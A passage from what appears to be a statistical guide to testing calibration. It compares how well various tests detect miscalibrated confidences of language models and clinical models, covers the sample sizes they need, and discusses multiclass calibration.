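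Pavlou and colleagues choose a sample size to reach a target standard error instead of an interval width. Across typical clinical models, a standard error of 0.15 required 40 to 280 events for the slope and 50 to 100 for the mean calibration intercept. With the running example's confidences, it requires about 730 answers (180 errors) for the slope and 250 answers (60 errors) for the intercept, and both error counts fall within those ranges.

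A calibration curve based on 100 patients can easily make a perfectly calibrated model look badly miscalibrated. Riley and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts whether patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed that its predictions were exactly right, drew 100 samples of 100 patients, with about 43 events in each, and plotted a calibration curve for each sample. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. For predictions between 0 and 5%, it ranged from about 0 to 30%.

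For the same model, Riley and colleagues calculated that 949 patients would narrow the confidence interval for the calibration slope to a width of 0.3. At the precision they chose for each measure, the ratio of observed to expected events required only 423 patients and the c-statistic 347. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* adds measures that depend on a classification threshold, and the slope still requires the largest sample. With 949 patients, the simulated calibration curves varied by 5 to 15 points across most predicted risks. Increasing the sample to 2,137 narrowed the slope's interval to 0.2 but improved the curves only slightly, so Riley and colleagues doubted that the larger sample was justified. They recommend simulating such curves at the planned sample size before collecting any data. If there are only a few confidence levels, an evaluator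 can calculate the expected variation at each level from a binomial distribution. For example, on 25 answers given with 90% confidence, a calibrated model gets between 80% and 100% right about 97% of the time.

The 100-event rule can also be stricter than necessary. Palazón-Bru, Folgado-de la Rosa and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems*, simulated a points score for deaths in intensive care and concluded that 640 patients with 69 deaths were enough. However, they judged sample size by how closely smoothed calibration curves followed the diagonal, which is a looser requirement than estimating the slope precisely.

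Most of this work aims for precise estimates rather than power. Pavlou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Peek and colleagues advised against using tests at all in validation because tests need such large samples. But precision and power depend on the same standard error, so avoiding tests doesn't solve the problem of a small sample. A set too small to give the slope a useful interval will also be too small to test it.

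### Which test detects which fault

The formulas above apply to tests that look for one kind of fault. To compare tests more broadly, take 200 answers, 50 at each of the running example's confidence levels, and four kinds of miscalibration:

- *Uniform overconfidence*: accuracy is 10 points below confidence at every level.
- *Excess spread*: the slope is 0.5 and the average is right.
- *Fault at 90%*: the model is right on 75% of its 90% answers and calibrated elsewhere.
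- *Fault at 70%*: the model is right on 55% of its 70% answers and calibrated elsewhere.

The table gives each test's power at the 5% significance level, rounded to the nearest 5%. The figures come from normal approximations, and accounting for whole-number counts would lower some of them by a few percentage points.

| Test | Uniform overconfidence | Excess spread | Fault at 90% | Fault at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
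| Mean confidence against accuracy | 90% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Intercept 0 and slope 1, score | 85% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Spiegelhalter | 90% | 15% | 55% | 20% |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, 4 groups | 85% | 35% | 75% | 45% |
| ECE, 4 bins, simulated p-value | 80% | 25% | 45% | 35% |

All five tests do well against uniform overconfidence. The mean test cannot detect excess spread because the errors cancel in the total, so it rejects about as often as it would for a calibrated model. Spiegelhalter's test does only a little better. The joint test does best of the five, but it still misses excess spread more than half the time. A test of the slope alone would detect it about 50% of the time.

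ECE never has the highest power in the table, even with a valid p-value, because it ignores how much each gap could vary by chance. A 15-point gap on 50 answers is 3.5 standard errors at 90% confidence but only 2.3 at 70%, and ECE gives both the same weight. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test divides each squared gap by its variance, so it has much higher power than ECE for the fault at 90%. ECE does have higher power than the joint test for the fault at 70%, because the joint test fits a straight line on the logit scale, which can't fit a dip at one level in the middle.

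Sadatsafavi and Petkau compared calibration tests on simulated samples of 100, 250 and 1,000, with 2,500 repetitions each. When the miscalibration was linear on the logit scale, the likelihood ratio version of the joint test had the most power, as theory predicts. When it was curved, the joint test could have low power, and a test that combines the mean with the running total of the residuals often did better.

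In Ebrahim's clinical simulations, when predictions were off by one percentage point on average, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with ten groups rejected 35% of the time, against about 40% for the joint test. At five points, the mean test rejected only 66% of the time, far less often than the joint test. These averages depend on the faults of the simulated models, and the mean test would have done relatively better if all the models had been uniformly overconfident.

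### When fewer degrees of freedom help

The pattern in the table depends on how much signal a test measures and how much it needs. The signal is the sum of the squared departures the test measures, each in standard errors, and it grows in proportion to the number of answers. The signal needed rises with the test's degrees of freedom, because measuring departures in more directions also adds noise. For 80% power at the 5% level, a chi-square test needs a signal of 7.85 with one degree of freedom, 9.6 with two, 11.9 with four and 16.2 with ten. If a fault lies entirely in the one direction that the mean test measures, a test with two degrees of freedom therefore needs 23% more answers than the mean test to detect it, and a test with ten needs about twice as many.

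Extra degrees of freedom are worth having only if they pick up enough extra signal:

| Signal with 200 answers | Uniform overconfidence | Excess spread | Fault at 90% | Fault at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean test, 1 degree of freedom | 11.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Joint test, 2 degrees of freedom | 13.0 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, 4 degrees of freedom | 13.1 | 3.8 | 12.5 | 5.4 |

Against excess spread, the joint test picks up nearly all the signal, so the two further degrees of freedom in the Hosmer-Lemeshow test add only noise. Against the fault at 70%, the joint test picks up less than a third of the signal, and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test has more power despite its higher threshold. The number of bins in ECE involves the same trade-off. Using a single bin raises ECE's power against uniform overconfidence from 80% to 90%, the same as the mean test, but leaves it unable to detect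 excess spread.

Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, measured this trade-off. Its test, EDGE, groups the predictions as the Hosmer-Lemeshow test does, but checks the residuals for only three smooth shapes: a tilt, a bend and a double bend. Compared with the ten-group Hosmer-Lemeshow test, EDGE had power 0.18 higher on average when the calibration curve was smoothly distorted, and 0.46 lower when the curve oscillated. In one scenario, where the curve crossed the diagonal twice, EDGE rejected calibration 7% of the time, while a test that smooths the residuals rejected it 99% of the time. The models were tested on the data used to fit them, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to fixed confidences, but a test restricted to a few shapes still gains power against those shapes and loses it against others.

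Coarse groups can also make miscalibration harder to detect when it affects only a few items. In the same study, Ebrahim set the true risk of the top 2% of patients 40% below its prediction, in samples of 1,000. EDGE had a power of 0.42 with groups of about 25 patients, but only 0.19 with ten groups of 100, because the 20 affected patients shared their group with 80 others. The same problem arises if a language model is overconfident only at 99% confidence and its 99% answers share a group with its 90% answers.

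With tens to a few hundred answers, an evaluator has too little data to test for every fault. The joint test is a reasonable default because it loses little power against uniform overconfidence and has the most power against excess spread. If the main concern is that the model is too confident overall, the mean test needs fewer answers. If the concern is miscalibration at one particular confidence level, it is better to collect more answers at that level and test it alone. With 50 answers at 70% confidence, a test of that level has about 63% power against the 15-point fault, compared with 45% for the best test in the table.

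Comparing two models requires a separate calculation. Kong and colleagues did this on labelled question sets for pairs made up of a base language model and a version trained to follow instructions. For each candidate size N, they drew 1,000 random subsets and computed the difference in ECE between the two models on each. The required size was the smallest N at which the base model had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of subsets. This method works only if a large labelled set exists, and it underestimates the required size when N is a large share of that set, because the subsets then overlap heavily and vary less than fresh samples would.

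## Miscalibration that a slope and intercept cannot show

The joint test of intercept 0 and slope 1 looks for a shift in the log odds and for confidences that are too spread out or too close together. It can miss a calibration curve that bends. Suppose a model answers 120 questions, 40 at each of three confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers expected if calibrated | Right answers observed | Accuracy |
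|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 23 | 57.5% |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 24 | 60% |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 39 | 97.5% |

Confidence is 15 points too high in the middle and 7.5 points too low at both ends. The model gets 86 answers right, exactly as many as its confidences imply, so the mean calibration intercept is 0. The three levels correspond to odds of 1, 3 and 9 to 1, so their logits are equally spaced at 0, 1.10 and 2.20. The residuals at these levels total +3, −6 and +3, which sum to 0 both as they are and when each is multiplied by its logit. Because both sums are 0 without any adjustment to the confidences, logistic regression gives a joint intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. All three versions of the joint test therefore give a statistic of 0 and a p-value of 1.

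A user would still be misled, because 40% of the answers given with 75% confidence are wrong, and these answers are hardly more reliable than those given with 50% confidence. The ECE, with one bin per confidence level, is 0.10. In label simulations, a calibrated model has an ECE that high 4% of the time, so here the ECE detects a fault that the regression cannot.

### T-Cal and the oscillating fault

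Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, built a test for faults of any shape, as long as the shape is not too jagged. Its statistic is a squared calibration error, debiased like the RMS error earlier but with the chance part estimated from the residuals:

T = Σ_b (n_b/n) · [gap_b² − Σ(y − c)²/n_b²],

where gap_b is accuracy minus mean confidence in bin b and the inner sum runs over the answers in the bin. For a calibrated model, T averages exactly 0. In the example above, the squared gaps average 0.0113 and the chance parts 0.0045, so T is 0.0067.

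The number of bins depends on how smooth the miscalibration is. Let g(c) be the accuracy at confidence c minus c. The Hölder condition, a standard way to limit how fast a function can change, requires for a smoothness s of at most 1 that

|g(c) − g(c′)| ≤ L · |c − c′|^s

for some constant L. If s and L are both 1, the gap can change by at most 5 points between 80% and 85% confidence. For larger s, a similar limit applies to the derivatives of g. The best number of bins is about n^(2/(4s+1)), which for s = 1 is 6 bins for 100 answers and 39 for 10,000. The smallest error that the test can reliably detect then shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4). Halving it takes 5.7 times as many answers, compared with four times for the mean test.

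No test can guarantee detection without a smoothness condition on g. Lee and colleagues prove that if g only has to be continuous, then for any 5% test and any sample size, there are models with a calibration error of 0.1 that the test detects at most about 5% of the time. This is because the gap can switch sign too quickly for a sample of that size to reveal it.

In the main simulation used to evaluate T-Cal, confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and accuracy alternated between too high and too low in many narrow bumps across the middle of the range. The simulation compared T-Cal with a score test of the intercept and slope and with a test based on ECE with a fixed number of bins. The critical values for the score and ECE tests were set by simulation. With 10,000 items, both tests missed oscillations that T-Cal found, because the fitted line averages over the bumps and opposite gaps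 between confidence and accuracy cancel inside any bin wider than a bump. With the same bins, a test using squared gaps also detected the miscalibration more often than one using the absolute gaps in ECE.

This is weak evidence against using the joint test on small evaluations. Lee and colleagues designed the fault to be hard to detect, and their samples had 2,000 to 10,000 items. They also gave T-Cal an advantage by setting its number of bins from the known smoothness of the fault. An evaluator who doesn't know the smoothness would need the adaptive version, which tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins and divides the 5% significance level among them. For 120 answers, its formula gives 12 bin counts, so the test would detect miscalibration only if at least one gave a p-value below 0.4%.

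Their results on real image classifiers give a better idea of how much a straight line misses. They recalibrated nine classifiers by Platt scaling, which fits an intercept and a slope on one set of images and applies them to new ones. T-Cal still rejected calibration for six of the nine, using 8,000 to 40,000 test images. On the three classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the ECE after Platt scaling was 1.4% to 1.9%. Recalibrating with a fifth-degree polynomial instead reduced it to between 0.6% and 0.7%, and T-Cal no longer rejected calibration. Correcting the curvature that Platt scaling missed therefore improved the ECE by only about one percentage point, too little for any test to detect with a few hundred answers. The calibration curves of language models that write their confidence as text may bend more, but these experiments did not include any such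 models.

### Why a benchmark found no power in the joint test

*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (July 2026) seems to give a stronger reason to avoid the joint test. It compares more than twenty tests on samples of 200 to 5,000, with 10,000 repetitions per scenario. To measure power, it generates data from a model with a squared term or an interaction, then fits a logistic regression without that term. The likelihood ratio version of the joint test, which the paper calls the unreliability index, had essentially no power. Spiegelhalter's test rejected correct models close to 0% of the time and also missed real faults.

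Neither result applies to a language model's confidences, because the benchmark tests each regression on the data used to fit it. On those data, maximum likelihood always gives the recalibration line an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, even if the regression is misspecified, so the joint test cannot detect miscalibration.

The same constraint affects Spiegelhalter's test. Its weight, 1 − 2c, is nearly a straight-line function of the logit when c is not too close to 0 or 1, so fitting also pushes the weighted sum of residuals towards zero. But the test's formula still divides by the variance the sum would have if the predictions were fixed, so the statistic is too small and the test rejects too rarely. In Ebrahim's clinical simulations, the joint test had substantial power on predictions that were fixed in advance, as a language model's confidences are.

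The five tests recommended in the benchmark all had more power than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. Two of these, McCullagh's test and the Osius-Rojek test, correct the sum of squared standardized residuals to account for the regression coefficients being estimated. A language model's confidences have no such coefficients, so these corrections don't apply to them.

The benchmark also includes a real example with 188 births, 58 of them with low birth weight. Its regression uses the mother's age, weight, race and smoking but omits two interactions that earlier researchers had identified. The recalibration line has an intercept of about 0 and a slope of about 1, as it must. The model was not rejected by any of the five recommended tests (p-values from 0.12 to 0.94) or by the Hosmer-Lemeshow test (p = 0.26). Only two tests that group patients with identical characteristics rejected it, with p-values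 of 0.027 and 0.013, and according to the benchmark their false-positive rates are only approximately right for such data. A smoothed calibration curve oscillated around the diagonal and dipped below it at predicted risks of 40% to 50%. Adding the interactions moved the curve back towards the diagonal, which the benchmark takes as confirmation that the oscillation was real.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Extra terms fitted to the same 188 births would tend to straighten the curve even if they captured only noise, and curves based on 100 patients varied widely in Riley and colleagues' simulations of a perfectly calibrated model. A missing interaction also does not necessarily cause error that depends on predicted risk alone. At the same predicted risk, the model's predictions can be too high for one group of mothers and too low for another, which is a failure of strong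 calibration. A test that uses only confidences and outcomes cannot detect this, so the high p-values may have been correct for what those tests measure.

### Alternatives on the same 120 answers

Several other tests can detect a bend. The table gives the results of some of them, and of the earlier tests, on the 120 answers from the start of this section.

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Intercept 0 and slope 1 | 1.00 |
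| Spiegelhalter | 0.77 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, 3 groups | 0.04 |
| ECE, 3 bins | 0.04 |
| Squared logit added to the regression | 0.003 |
| Kernel test, typical bandwidth | about 0.2 |
| Kernel test, very narrow bandwidth | 0.06 |
| Range of the cumulative differences | 0.33 |

The example favours the squared term because the fault is a single smooth bend. With an oscillating fault, the order would be different.

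**Polynomials and the GiViTI belt.** The most direct remedy is to let the line curve. With x as the logit of confidence, the GiViTI test fits

logit P(correct) = a + b·x + d·x² + …

and uses a likelihood ratio to test whether the fitted curve differs from the diagonal. It chooses the number of terms by forward selection, adding the next power only if the fit improves by more than a set threshold. It also draws a confidence belt around the curve, which shows the range of confidence where the model departs from the diagonal. The version that the benchmark recommends is for models tested on their own fitting data. Confidences fixed before scoring need the external version.

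An evaluator can test for a single bend in one line of R:

```
anova(glm(y ~ x, binomial), glm(y ~ x + I(x^2), binomial), test = "LRT")
```

In the example, adding the squared term increases the likelihood ratio statistic by 8.7 on one degree of freedom, for a p-value of 0.003. In the running example, the joint score test accounts for 11.26 of the 11.85 in the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, which leaves almost no curvature to detect.

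Each extra term uses up a degree of freedom. If the observed accuracies in the 120-answer example were the true ones, a test of the bend alone would need about 115 answers for 80% power, and a joint test of the intercept, slope and bend would need about 160. If the gaps were half as large, the tests would need about 460 and 640 answers. A model with k confidence levels also supports polynomial terms only up to degree k − 1, and with few wrong answers a higher-degree term can cause separation. The evaluator should decide whether to include a squared term before seeing the accuracies. If forward selection chooses the terms, the evaluator has to repeat the selection for every set of simulated labels.

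An evaluator can test calibration with a smoothed curve, such as a loess curve, by averaging its squared distance from the diagonal and comparing the result with the values from simulated labels. The result depends on how many neighbouring answers the smoother averages over. One smoothing test in the benchmark uses about √n answers by default, or ten out of 100. At 80% confidence, the average of ten answers has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Wider smoothing reduces this noise but can flatten a bend in the curve. If the model uses only a few confidence levels, the observed accuracy at each level, with an interval, shows the same pattern without a smoother.

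**Kernel tests.** Widmann and colleagues compare answers in pairs. For right-or-wrong labels, their unbiased statistic is the average over all pairs of

(yᵢ − cᵢ) · k(cᵢ, cⱼ) · (yⱼ − cⱼ),

where the kernel k is a weight that is largest when the two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. If the model is calibrated, the residuals are independent with mean zero and the average is zero in expectation. If answers with similar confidence tend to err in the same direction, it is positive. For a suitable kernel, called universal, the true value is zero only if the model is calibrated, so the test can in principle detect a fault of any shape.

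In simulations with 250 items and ten classes, the version of the test that relies on a large-sample approximation had about the right false-positive rate and was quite powerful, but both miscalibrated models were badly wrong. One drew every label at random regardless of the prediction, and the other replaced half the labels with the first class. Widmann and colleagues also derive p-value bounds that hold for any sample size and distribution, but tests based on them had little power. With 100 answers and a kernel that never exceeds 1, such a bound falls below 5% only if the statistic is above about 0.35, while a uniform 10-point gap gives at most 0.01. Label simulation gives a valid p-value without this loss of power.

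The evaluator's main remaining choice is the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Widmann and colleagues used the median distance between predictions and left the best choice to future research. In the 120-answer example, the median bandwidth lets the opposite gaps at 75% and 90% partly offset each other, and the p-value is about 0.2. A bandwidth so narrow that each confidence level counts separately gives a p-value of 0.06. Because the bandwidth affects the result, the evaluator should fix it before scoring.

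### Running totals and intervals

Cumulative tests avoid bins and bandwidths altogether. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of the residuals, divided by n:

C_k = (1/n) · Σ_{j≤k} (yⱼ − cⱼ).

On a plot of C_k against k/n, the slope over any stretch is the average miscalibration there, so a calibrated model gives a roughly flat line. Two statistics measure departures from flatness: the line's largest distance from zero and its range (highest point minus lowest, counting the start at zero). If the model is calibrated and n is large, dividing either statistic by √(Σc(1−c))/n gives a ratio with a known distribution. The ratio averages 1.25 for the largest distance and 1.60 for the range.

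In the running example, the model's accuracy is below its confidence at every level, so the cumulative total drops steadily to −0.10 and both statistics equal 0.10. The ratio is 2.39, and the large-sample p-values are 0.034 for the largest distance and 0.067 for the range. The mean test gives a smaller p-value, 0.017, because it uses only the final total, where the effect of a uniform shortfall is largest. The cumulative tests also have to allow for peaks and dips before that point.

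Tests based on the running total of residuals do poorly on the 120-answer example. The total goes from 0 to +3, down to −3 and back to 0, so the range is 6/120, or 0.05. A calibrated model would have a range at least that large 33% of the time. These tests are good at detecting long stretches of error in one direction, but here the errors change direction twice in only three confidence levels.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues emphasise that their statistics leave nothing to tune, so analysts cannot adjust them to get the result they want. But the reference distribution is exact only as the number of items grows without bound, and their examples have at least 1,300 items. The method also requires all confidences to be different, and they break ties at random. If a model gives 80% confidence for forty answers, the order of those answers would affect the statistic. Adding the residuals one whole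 confidence level at a time removes the effect of order, and simulating the labels avoids relying on the large-sample distribution.

### Why ECE cannot be tested in general

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, say a calibration measure should be both *testable* and *actionable*. It is testable if we can tell from a finite sample whether it is close to zero, whatever the distribution of the data. It is actionable if a small value guarantees that people who act on the confidences make nearly the best decisions those confidences allow.

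ECE is actionable but not testable. Suppose a model's confidences are spread continuously around 75%. In one scenario, each answer has a 75% chance of being right. In another, each exact confidence value is either always right or always wrong, and the always-right values make up three quarters of every tiny interval. The true ECE is close to 0 in the first scenario and 0.375 in the second, but the data look the same because no exact value occurs twice. Rossellini and colleagues prove that any procedure that guarantees a model with low ECE for every possible distribution must usually return one whose outputs take a limited number of values.

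The proof rules out an assumption-free guarantee that the true ECE is small. It does not affect the ECE test with simulated labels, and it applies only to continuous scores, such as token probabilities. A model that states whole percentages has at most 101 levels, so an evaluator with enough answers at each level can estimate its ECE. With 100 answers spread over 30 levels, though, the evaluator is not much better off than with continuous scores.

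A testable measure can also be useless for decisions. Distance from calibration is the average change in confidence needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated model. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, a model is right 75% of the time and states 74% confidence whenever it is right and 76% whenever it is wrong. Changing every confidence by one percentage point, to 75%, would make the model calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. But a user who accepts only answers with at least 75% confidence would accept every wrong answer and reject every right one.

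Their own proposal, the cutoff calibration error, is the largest total miscalibration over any interval of confidence:

sup_I |E[(Y − C) · 1{C ∈ I}]|,

where the indicator is 1 if the confidence C falls in the interval I. The sample version is the range of Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' cumulative differences, so it is 0.10 in the running example and 0.05 in the 120-answer example.

The measure is useful for decisions that use a cutoff. Suppose a user accepts answers with a confidence of at least τ, and the loss is τ for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − τ for rejecting a right one. Switching to any other rule that accepts more readily as confidence rises can reduce the average loss by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. If the observed accuracies in the 120-answer example are the true ones, a user with τ = 0.7 accepts the answers given with 75% confidence, although only 60% of them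 are right. Rejecting them would reduce the average loss per question by 0.033, which is within the limit of 0.10.

The measure comes with a guarantee that, with 95% probability, the estimate is within 22.4/√n of the true value, where n is the number of answers. Because the error can never exceed 1, this bound is uninformative below about 500 answers, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 50,000. The bound is conservative, but a smaller evaluation still has to rely on label simulation.

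In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to improve on the cutoff measure, which they criticize for covering only decision rules that move in one direction as confidence rises. Their measure covers all rules if the user first rounds the confidences to a grid. They also show that a binned ECE gives this wider guarantee with the same rounding, although its estimation error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows.

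Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the answers by confidence, multiply each residual by the next one and average the products. Neighbouring answers have almost the same confidence, so the average approximates the squared calibration error without bins. One of their two tests is valid at any sample size. With 100 answers and confidences distributed as in the running example, it rejects only if the statistic exceeds 0.095, about what a uniform gap of 31 points would produce. Their other test, which is for large samples, has 80% power against a uniform gap of about 21 points, while the mean test has the same power against a gap of about 12 points.

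## Multiple-choice questions and full probability vectors

On a multiple-choice question, a model can give a probability for every option, not only for the one it chooses. An evaluator can take these from the token probabilities of the option letters or ask the model for a percentage per option, then rescale them to add up to 1. Each question then yields a probability vector (p₁, …, p_k) and a correct option, and the evaluator has to decide how much of the vector to test.

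- *Top-label calibration* concerns only the chosen option. Among answers chosen with probability c, a share c is right.
- *Classwise calibration* takes each option singly. Whenever option j has probability c, it is right with frequency c.
- *Full calibration* concerns the whole vector. Among questions with the same vector, every option j is right with frequency p_j.

With two options, classwise and full calibration coincide, but top-label calibration is weaker. For example, a model might choose A and B equally often, always with 70% confidence, and be right 80% of the time when it chooses A and 60% of the time when it chooses B. It is right 70% of the time overall, so it has top-label calibration but neither of the other two kinds. With three options, the chosen option's probability can be exactly right while the others are wrong, as an example from Resin and colleagues shows. Suppose a model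 gives the same vector to every question:

| Option | Stated probability | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 10% |

The model chooses A with 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time, so it has perfect top-label calibration. It is not fully calibrated, because C is correct far less often than the model predicts and B far more often, enough that a user who always picked B would do better than the model.

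Full calibration implies the other two, but classwise calibration does not imply top-label calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a counterexample with 40 questions:

| Stated for A, B, C | Questions | Times A, B, C is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 10 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 10 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 40%, 60%, 0% | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 10 | 2, 7, 1 |

The model gives option A a probability of 40% in the first and third rows, and A is right in 8 of those 20 questions, which is exactly 40%. The frequencies also match for every other option and probability. But in the first and second rows, where the model's chosen option has a probability of 40%, that option is right in only 7 of 20 questions, or 35%.

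Papers use these names inconsistently. Resin and colleagues list some work that uses "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition, in which the chosen option's probability must be calibrated for each option separately, and other work that uses "marginal calibration" to mean classwise calibration. Their own definition also covers ties, which are common when a model states round percentages. If A and B both have 40%, it counts the answer as right if either is correct and compares the result with 80%, their combined probability.

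The definition that matters depends on who uses the probabilities. A user who sees one answer and one percentage needs only top-label calibration, and every test described so far applies without change. Widmann and colleagues give an example where this isn't enough, in which a model grades a tumour from 1 to 4 and gives either (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3). Grade 1 has a probability of 50% in both, but the risk of having missed a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 20% in the first and 40% in the second. A doctor who acts on that risk needs the rest of the vector to be calibrated too.

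Evaluators can usually run only the top-label test on free-text answers. Without a fixed list of alternatives, a model that assigns 70% to its answer does not specify how the other 30% is divided, and the grader records only whether the answer was right. An evaluator could ask for the two best answers with a probability for each, then treat the result as a three-option question whose options are the first answer, the second answer and neither. This requires grading two answers per question, and it tests the model on a different prompt from the one users see.

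### Regression on the whole vector

The calibration intercept and slope have a counterpart for several options. In *Assessing calibration of multinomial risk prediction models* (2014), van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues replace the logistic regression with a multinomial one, which models the odds of each outcome against a reference outcome. With option 1 as the reference, a model's stated log odds for option m are L_m = log(p_m/p₁). The regression is

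log[P(Y = j)/P(Y = 1)] = a_j + Σ_m b_jm · L_m, for j = 2, …, k,

where the sum runs over m = 2, …, k. For a four-option question there are three such equations, for B, C and D against A, and each contains all three stated log odds.

If the model is fully calibrated, every intercept a_j is 0, every slope on an option's own log odds (b_jj) is 1, and every cross-term, such as the effect of C's log odds on B's, is 0. A likelihood ratio test compares the fitted equations with the stated vectors. Fixing the slopes at 1 and the cross-terms at 0 leaves only the intercepts to estimate, which correspond to the mean calibration intercept.

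It may seem natural to drop the cross-terms altogether, but Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, warn that the result then depends on which option is the reference. The reason is visible with three options. Without cross-terms or intercepts, and with A as the reference, the fitted log odds of C against B are

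b_C · log(p_C/p_A) − b_B · log(p_B/p_A).

If b_B and b_C are equal, this is that common slope times log(p_C/p_B), and the reference doesn't matter. If they differ, p_A stays in the formula, so choosing B as the reference would give a different model. Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, add that changing the reference changes which slopes the validation estimates. They therefore plan for every pair of outcomes, not only the pairs that include the reference.

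### The Multicategory Linear Log Odds test

Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, propose a test that leaves out the cross-terms and accepts the dependence on the reference. For c options, with the last one as the reference, their Multicategory Linear Log Odds (MCLLO) formula turns the stated probabilities x into recalibrated probabilities g:

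log(g_j/g_c) = log δ_j + γ_j · log(x_j/x_c), for j = 1, …, c − 1.

Each δ multiplies an option's odds against the reference, and each γ is a slope. A calibrated model has all of them equal to 1. If ℓ is the log-likelihood, the sum over questions of the log probability given to the right option, the test statistic is

λ = 2 · [ℓ(fitted δ and γ) − ℓ(all δ and γ equal to 1)].

If the model is calibrated, the test statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 2(c − 1) degrees of freedom for large samples. Vennos and colleagues found that the choice of reference had very small effects in their data. An evaluator can check whether the same holds for a new dataset by repeating the test with another reference, but should decide in advance which p-value to use.

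Their simulations used ten options, sets of 400 to 5,000 items, and 1,000 repetitions per setting. The predictions were calibrated except for one option, whose odds were off by a factor of 1 (no fault) to 1.4. They report that the test controlled its false alarm rate and detected the fault more often when the set or the fault was larger.

A short calculation gives an upper limit on that power. The signal from a factor of 1.4 is (log 1.4)² times the sum of p(1−p) for the affected option. If the ten options are right equally often, p(1−p) averages at most 0.09, so the signal is at most about 0.010 per item. With 18 degrees of freedom, the power is then at most about 17% with 400 items and 43% with 1,000, and reaching 80% takes at least 2,000 items. The simulations did not include sets as small as a typical language model evaluation of 100 or 200 questions, so the test's false positive rate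 at those sizes is unknown.

One of their case studies comes closer. A random forest, which predicts by letting many decision trees vote, sorted people into seven weight categories. The test used 12 parameters on 132 people, or one for every 11 people, and rejected calibration with p = 0.014. When they fitted the same 12 parameters to 396 other people, one category had an odds factor of 0.002 and a slope of 4.7, while the other slopes were between 1.7 and 2.8. Estimates that extreme suggest the data were close to separation.

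### Too many parameters for 100 questions

The full multinomial regression has k − 1 equations with k parameters each, or k(k − 1) parameters in all, while the MCLLO test has 2(k − 1).

| Options | Intercepts only | MCLLO | Full regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 90 |

Machine learning papers count parameters slightly differently because they give the reference option its own. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) lists 2k parameters for vector scaling, which resembles the MCLLO formula, and k(k + 1) for matrix scaling, which resembles the full regression.

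The clinical studies that used the full regression had far more data per parameter than most language model evaluations. Van Hoorde and colleagues illustrated it on 1,107 patients with ovarian tumours and 550 with testicular cancer. Van Calster and colleagues applied it to a model for early pregnancies that ultrasound can't locate, using data from 1,422 women at one hospital and 873 at another. The model has three outcomes, so the regression has six parameters. Even in the larger group, only 128 women had the rarest outcome, an ectopic pregnancy.

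With 100 four-option questions, each letter is the correct answer about 25 times, and the full regression estimates 12 parameters. With ten options, each letter is correct about ten times, and the regression estimates 90. The fit may then have no finite solution, and the chi-square approximation to the p-value is unreliable. Berta and colleagues note that matrix scaling without a penalty is known to overfit drastically. Their method starts from a single slope and penalises every further parameter, less strongly when there are more data.

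### Option letters are arbitrary

In medicine, "ectopic pregnancy" means the same thing for every patient, so a separate intercept for it shows whether a medical model overestimates that risk. In multiple-choice questions, option B may be a date in one question and a chemical in the next, so an intercept for B can only show whether a language model gives too much or too little probability to the second option. This position bias may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't tell the user whether the model is overconfident about its knowledge.

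Small sets also give imprecise estimates of such preferences. Suppose the running example's 100 answers are to four-option questions, and the model chooses each letter equally often and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other three. If the model is calibrated, the estimated shift in the log odds of A has a standard error of about 0.32, even with every other parameter held at its ideal value. The preference would have to change A's odds by a factor of about 2.4 for a test to detect it 80% of the time.

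If position is a concern, the evaluator can ask each question with the options in several orders and average the probability given to each answer, whatever its position. The averages no longer depend much on position, but the test then measures the calibration of the averaged vectors, not of the probabilities from a single prompt.

Another remedy is to relabel the options by rank, so that option 1 always has the highest stated probability, option 2 the next highest, and so on. The intercept for option 2 then shows whether the model's second choice is right more or less often than stated. If the evaluator breaks ties without looking at the answer key, the relabelling uses only the stated probabilities and is therefore harmless under the null hypothesis.

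When every question has the same options, such as "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough information", each letter can have the same meaning throughout the set. Separate intercepts are then useful for measuring whether the model gives too much or too little probability to each option, and the evaluator should plan a set large enough to estimate them.

### One shared slope

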